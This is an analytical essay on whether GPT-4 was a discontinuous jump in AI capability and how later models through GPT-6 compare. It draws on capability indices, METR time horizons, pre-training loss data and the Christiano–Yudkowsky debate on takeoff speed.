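The table applies AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity to GPT-4, starting from March 2022. The last two rows calculate the earlier rate only from models released before GPT-4, so GPT-4 is not compared with a trend that already includes it.

| Measure and source of the earlier rate | Worth of the step (years) | Time passed (years) | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
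| Epoch AI's index, 8.3 points a year | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Epoch AI's index, line drawn without GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Time horizon, GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Time horizon, GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Even the last row falls far short of ten years, and starting the count at ChatGPT's launch would add only about nine months. To reach ten years at METR's usual doubling rate, GPT-4 would have needed a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about three and a half working years. On Epoch AI's index, it would have needed about 210 points. The highest score among the record-holders in the September 2026 data is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

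The threshold is so hard to meet in a fast-moving field that a step can fall short of it and still be unusual. A lead of one or two years matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for a model.

### What models in between would have shown

OpenAI has published no scores for models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in size, but other developers' models give an idea of what those scores would have been. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single method. Capability rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about nine points on the index, ranging from roughly seven to eleven across the families.

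If compute grew by the same factor from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then GPT-4 used 8.2 times as much compute as GPT-3.5. The trend in Meta's models predicts a gain of about 8.4 points from that increase alone, and the actual gain was 7.2. Better training methods should have added to the gain, so no unexplained leap is needed to account for it. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's compute and its models may respond to compute differently from Meta's.

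If OpenAI had released a finished model at each doubling of compute, two models would have come between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with about 121.0 and 123.4 points on the index. The four models would have scored 67, 77, 84 and 90 per cent on the invented medium benchmark above. Users would have noticed a series of useful upgrades, but none would have become the standard example of a generational leap.

Checkpoints from the GPT-4 run would have been harder to interpret. In a 78-day run, GPT-4 would have used as much compute as GPT-3.5 by about day 10. But *EvoLM* showed that unfinished models do worse than finished ones. The early checkpoints would have scored too low, so GPT-4 would have seemed to improve faster during the run than a series of finished models would have.

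Testing more intermediate models might not have made every change look gradual. It could have shown whether GPT-4's reversal on Hindsight Neglect, the betting task, was gradual, but no public evidence shows this.

### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, made the best-known case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. Even this gradual growth would be far faster than any in history.

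Christiano's central argument is that before anyone can build an AI system with an enormous effect, someone can build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. If many people are competing and there is money in it, somebody will do so first. Large leaps happen mainly where few people were trying, or where a design is worthless until its last piece is in place. The usual counterexample is human evolution, since people have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with brains only a few times larger. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, so a large gain was easy to get once that ability began to matter. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so they have less reason to leave such gains untouched.

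GPT-4 fits this account well. A year earlier, OpenAI was already selling a weaker version, GPT-3.5, and Google had models of similar ability to GPT-3.5 in its laboratories. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from small training runs. On the broadest available measure, GPT-4 was at most about nine months ahead of the trend. The main gap in the case is that Christiano's claim concerns economic effects, which neither the index nor the time horizons measure.

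### The case for abrupt progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors in small steps, without any special increase in selection pressure, and their descendants went from making stone tools to building spacecraft. He concluded that steady changes inside a mind can produce an enormous change in what it can do. He expected an even sharper change once AI systems could improve AI systems, because each gain would speed up the next.

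Yudkowsky debated the question with Christiano at length in 2021, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published the conversations. He accepted that some measures, such as loss, improve smoothly. But he objected that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would come with a given loss, so people could not learn what they needed to know from the smooth curve. On this view, someone who finds a smooth measure after the event has not predicted anything.

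GPT-4 gives this argument some support too. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss but published no advance forecast of its exam results or the reversal on Hindsight Neglect. The forecasters Steinhardt commissioned had a full set of earlier scores and still underestimated the MATH score by a factor of four. An index that averages dozens of benchmarks also tends to look smooth even if individual abilities appear abruptly, and a single dangerous ability may matter more than the average.

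Christiano and Yudkowsky could both accept every measurement in this section. They disagree about whether the smooth measures determine the consequences, and about what happens when AI does most of the research on AI. GPT-4 provides little evidence on the second question because people designed and trained it. On the first question, it supports Christiano's view about general ability but does not refute Yudkowsky's point about particular abilities.

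Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast they disagreed on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as above 16 per cent. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is modest evidence. Neither model solved the hardest problem, which Christiano had given an AI a 4 per cent chance of solving.

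## Whether later models brought a comparable jump, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's models improved more than three times as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people still found GPT-5 disappointing, largely because they had already been using models nearly as good. Pre-training then improved sharply in 2026, when some of the strongest models were again not available to the public.

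### The steps between GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table uses the December 2025 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. The steps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Date | ECI | Step from the row above | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
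| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | 1.1 | 9.2 (November version) |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 | 6.9 | 22 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 7.0 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 4.5 | 91 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 | 2.0 | No figure |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 1.3 | 137 |

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o barely raised the score. It rose more with o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The score rose 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1, about twice the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

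People did not react to o1 as they had to GPT-4, partly because progress had become faster and reached them in smaller steps. GPT-4 raised the best score from any company by 7.2 points, and no later model in Epoch AI's December 2025 data raised it by as much. OpenAI's o1 came closest, beating the previous record by 5.9 points. But that record, held by the smaller o1-mini, was only three months old, while GPT-4's predecessor had held the record for a year.

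The gains were also harder for most people to notice. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, published soon after GPT-5's release, points out that reasoning models improved most in technical subjects such as programming and mathematics, where non-experts cannot easily judge the answers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given o1 the name GPT-5. His *GPT-5* repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 for the name and found that each fell short.

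### GPT-4.5 and the limits of size

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, was the clearest test since GPT-4 of what a larger pre-training run could do. OpenAI's naming custom suggests it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) called it its largest model but "not a frontier model", because it did worse than o1 and the smaller o3-mini on most tests of dangerous abilities. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, between GPT-4o's and o1's.

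Wildeford noted that many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5 because it did not improve on the best existing models. It looks better next to GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning. GPT-4.5 scored 7.4 points higher on the index than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, slightly more than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the error ranges overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. On OpenAI's factual questions about people, GPT-4o answered 28 per cent correctly and GPT-4.5 answered 78 per cent, while the rate of invented answers fell from 52 to 19 per cent.

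A half-generation step therefore seems to have produced roughly the same gain as in 2023. But o1 had come out ten weeks earlier and scored five points higher than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 had followed GPT-4 with no reasoning models in between, many people would probably have seen it as a worthy successor because of its 11-point gain.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training. It also required far less additional compute, because post-training had used only about a hundredth as much as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

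In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost 200 million dollars to pre-train and 2 million to post-train. With the new methods, OpenAI could match GPT-4.5's overall performance with 20 million dollars of pre-training and the same 2 million of post-training, cutting the total from 202 million to 22 million. It could then spend more on post-training to produce a model that was both better than GPT-4.5 and cheaper to train.

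OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because, according to Epoch AI, it was short of time. Post-training at that scale needs a lot of high-quality training data and many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Wildeford inferred from GPT-5's response speed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

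Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The central estimate is only about three times GPT-4's compute, whereas each new GPT generation had customarily used a hundred times as much as the last. These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 was probably not cheaper to develop overall.

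### A large total and a small last step

GPT-5 scored 24.2 points higher on the index than GPT-4 but only 1.3 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. o3-pro's error range includes GPT-5's score, so the scores don't establish that GPT-5 was better. Since April 2024, scores have risen by about 15.5 points a year, a pace at which a 1.3-point gain takes about a month.

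The improvement users saw depended on which models they had used before. Wildeford estimated that about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users did not pay, and thought GPT-5 was a bigger improvement for them than for experts. Free users who had relied on GPT-4o moved to GPT-5 without using most of the models in between. But they did not get the full 22-point gain over GPT-4o, because Epoch AI's score is for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and free users seemed not to get extended reasoning.

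The 24-point gain covers a full version number, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 covers half of one, so a fairer comparison starts from GPT-3. The data do not include a score for the original GPT-3, but InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 104.6. GPT-4 scored 21 points higher, which is close to the later gain, though the scores from that period are very uncertain.

Epoch AI made the same comparison with METR's time horizons. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The table also accounts for how long each step between models took.

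| Step | Days between releases | Increase | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,020 | 36-fold | 197 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 25-fold | 189 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 364 | 9-fold | 115 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 1.5-fold | 192 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but took less time, so the pace was almost the same. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took an ordinary amount of time overall, but its second half, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, was unusually fast. METR's scale probably exaggerates progress in that range. People who compared GPT-5 with ChatGPT's first upgrade in 2023 were comparing it with that faster half.

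Wildeford had also used the earlier trend to forecast GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90 per cent range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, within that range, whereas GPT-4 had exceeded most forecasts.

### The case that GPT-5 was a lesser advance

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described the model as "a significant leap in intelligence" over all its earlier ones. Many journalists disagreed, and Obsolete collected headlines from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times that suggested AI progress was slowing or had hit a wall.

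New Scientist's Alex Wilkins wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, he named HumanEval and MMLU. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67 per cent and GPT-5 solved 93.4 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86 per cent and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher.

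Neither MMLU nor HumanEval could have shown another gain that large, because the best scores on both were near the maximum. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93 per cent without cheating. GPT-4 had scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, which left about seven points for later models to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained less than half as many points as GPT-4 had, but it failed only a fifth as many problems as GPT-4.

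GPT-5's advance looks very large on newer benchmarks, but this comparison is skewed too, because researchers design new benchmarks around what current models cannot do. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems, Obsolete reports 2.8 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 per cent for GPT-5. Epoch AI acknowledged the problem in its own comparison of the two generations. It chose widely cited tests from each period that the earlier model had struggled with, so both steps were bound to look large. Because the two sets of tests were different, the results cannot show which step was larger.

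Critics have a stronger argument that does not depend on saturated tests. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with clear, checkable answers, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Wildeford warned that scores may therefore overstate how much models have improved at other tasks. He found that GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer, and the mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement in mathematical work. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5 in a wide range of subjects, though barely on the writing exams OpenAI gave it.

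Obsolete defended GPT-5 but conceded that a later model can make an equal gain in score without becoming useful in comparably new ways. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and once its successors could, they became useful to ordinary people for the first time. It is therefore reasonable to think GPT-5 mattered less than GPT-4 to many users, but the evidence does not support the claim that progress had stopped.

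### GPT-6 and the return of pre-training

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. The two previous whole-number steps had taken 29 and 34 months. Ganglani (2026), in *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?*, described it as OpenAI's most capable model, built for long computer tasks such as writing code and filling in forms. OpenAI said it came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to call it AGI. Hale (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, called it a major upgrade for businesses but also reported experts' concerns. Commentators who had asked after GPT-5 whether progress was ending were now asking whether it had reached a milestone.

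Better evidence about the size of the step came in November, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The figures use natural logarithms, and the test text was again part of OpenAI's own program code.

The table's losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses and the capability scores are from a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. The scores use Anthropic's version of the capability index, so they differ slightly from Epoch AI's.

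| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| Model that began producing major mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% | |

Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then barely changed for years, except in GPT-4.5. It fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, almost twice as much. By this measure, the first improvement in pre-training comparable to GPT-4's came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

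Loss does not measure what a model learns in post-training. GPT-4o scored 22 points less than o3, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. The models therefore kept improving during the flat years, which reflect a change in how OpenAI improved them.

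The curve has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might come from the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the acceleration, and saw a "huge leap" in pre-training from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

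Yudkowsky responded to the curve by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He had made the same objection to smooth measures before, and GPT-4o and o3 are evidence for it, since nobody could have told them apart by their loss.

The index suggests that progress sped up in 2026 as well. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems helping with research. The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning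 models a year later. Both explanations concern a faster pace over many releases rather than a single step like GPT-4.

### Strong models out of public reach again

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first limited it to partners in the Project Glasswing programme, who used it to find and fix software weaknesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If METR's tests had stayed comparable, that was at least seven times the time horizon of GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Other models already available to the public had achieved part of this gain.

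People outside the programme could see some of its effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the pre-Mythos monthly record. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, but it doesn't show how many Mythos found.

The public got access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. The export controls described earlier interrupted access three days later, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its training ended, but that period is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which is counted from an announcement. Still, Mythos Preview was public knowledge in the spring of 2026, whereas hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew in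 the winter of 2022 that GPT-4 existed.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

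Outsiders could judge this work better than GPT-4's exam results. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, which doesn't require access to the model. Outsiders could learn much less from the proofs about how the model would handle other work. In 2023, users found out within days how GPT-4 did on their own tasks, but in October no one outside OpenAI could test the mathematics model that way.

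The companies also had stronger models that they had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's data, notes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. The last model on Pachocki's curve is also unreleased and has a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

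Obsolete predicted in 2025 that no company would repeat the GPT-4 moment unless it automated AI research, and that such a company would have strong reasons to keep its discovery secret. In 2026, companies withheld their best models for a time but published evidence of what the models could do. The public could therefore learn of an advance well before using it, which spreads the surprise over a longer period.

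### What a generation means now

Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. That threshold is less than five times Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, too small an increase for even half a generation under OpenAI's old custom.

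*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, so a shift of compute from pre-training to a later stage cannot explain the low total. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. He also expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the algorithms research, even if training runs did not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

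Because of the word "most", the statement would still be true if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, had used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. It also covers only one company, and McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. OpenAI may well have returned to larger runs. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep producing gains for so little compute much longer than a year. Pachocki's data don't show whether OpenAI's runs grew, since they give each model's loss and date but not its compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis.

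The old custom might still work if a generation were defined as a fixed increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as additional operations. Mark Chen had already included efficiency when he explained GPT-4.5's name. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate held for three years, a model trained in 2026 with GPT-4's compute would match one trained in 2023 with about 200 times as much. That would be more than a full generation of progress without any increase in operations.

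Outsiders can estimate how many operations a training run used from the developer's chips and the length of the run, but they cannot see the developer's methods. McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations, like the one in Biden's 2023 order, could miss some very capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, the level the EU already uses.
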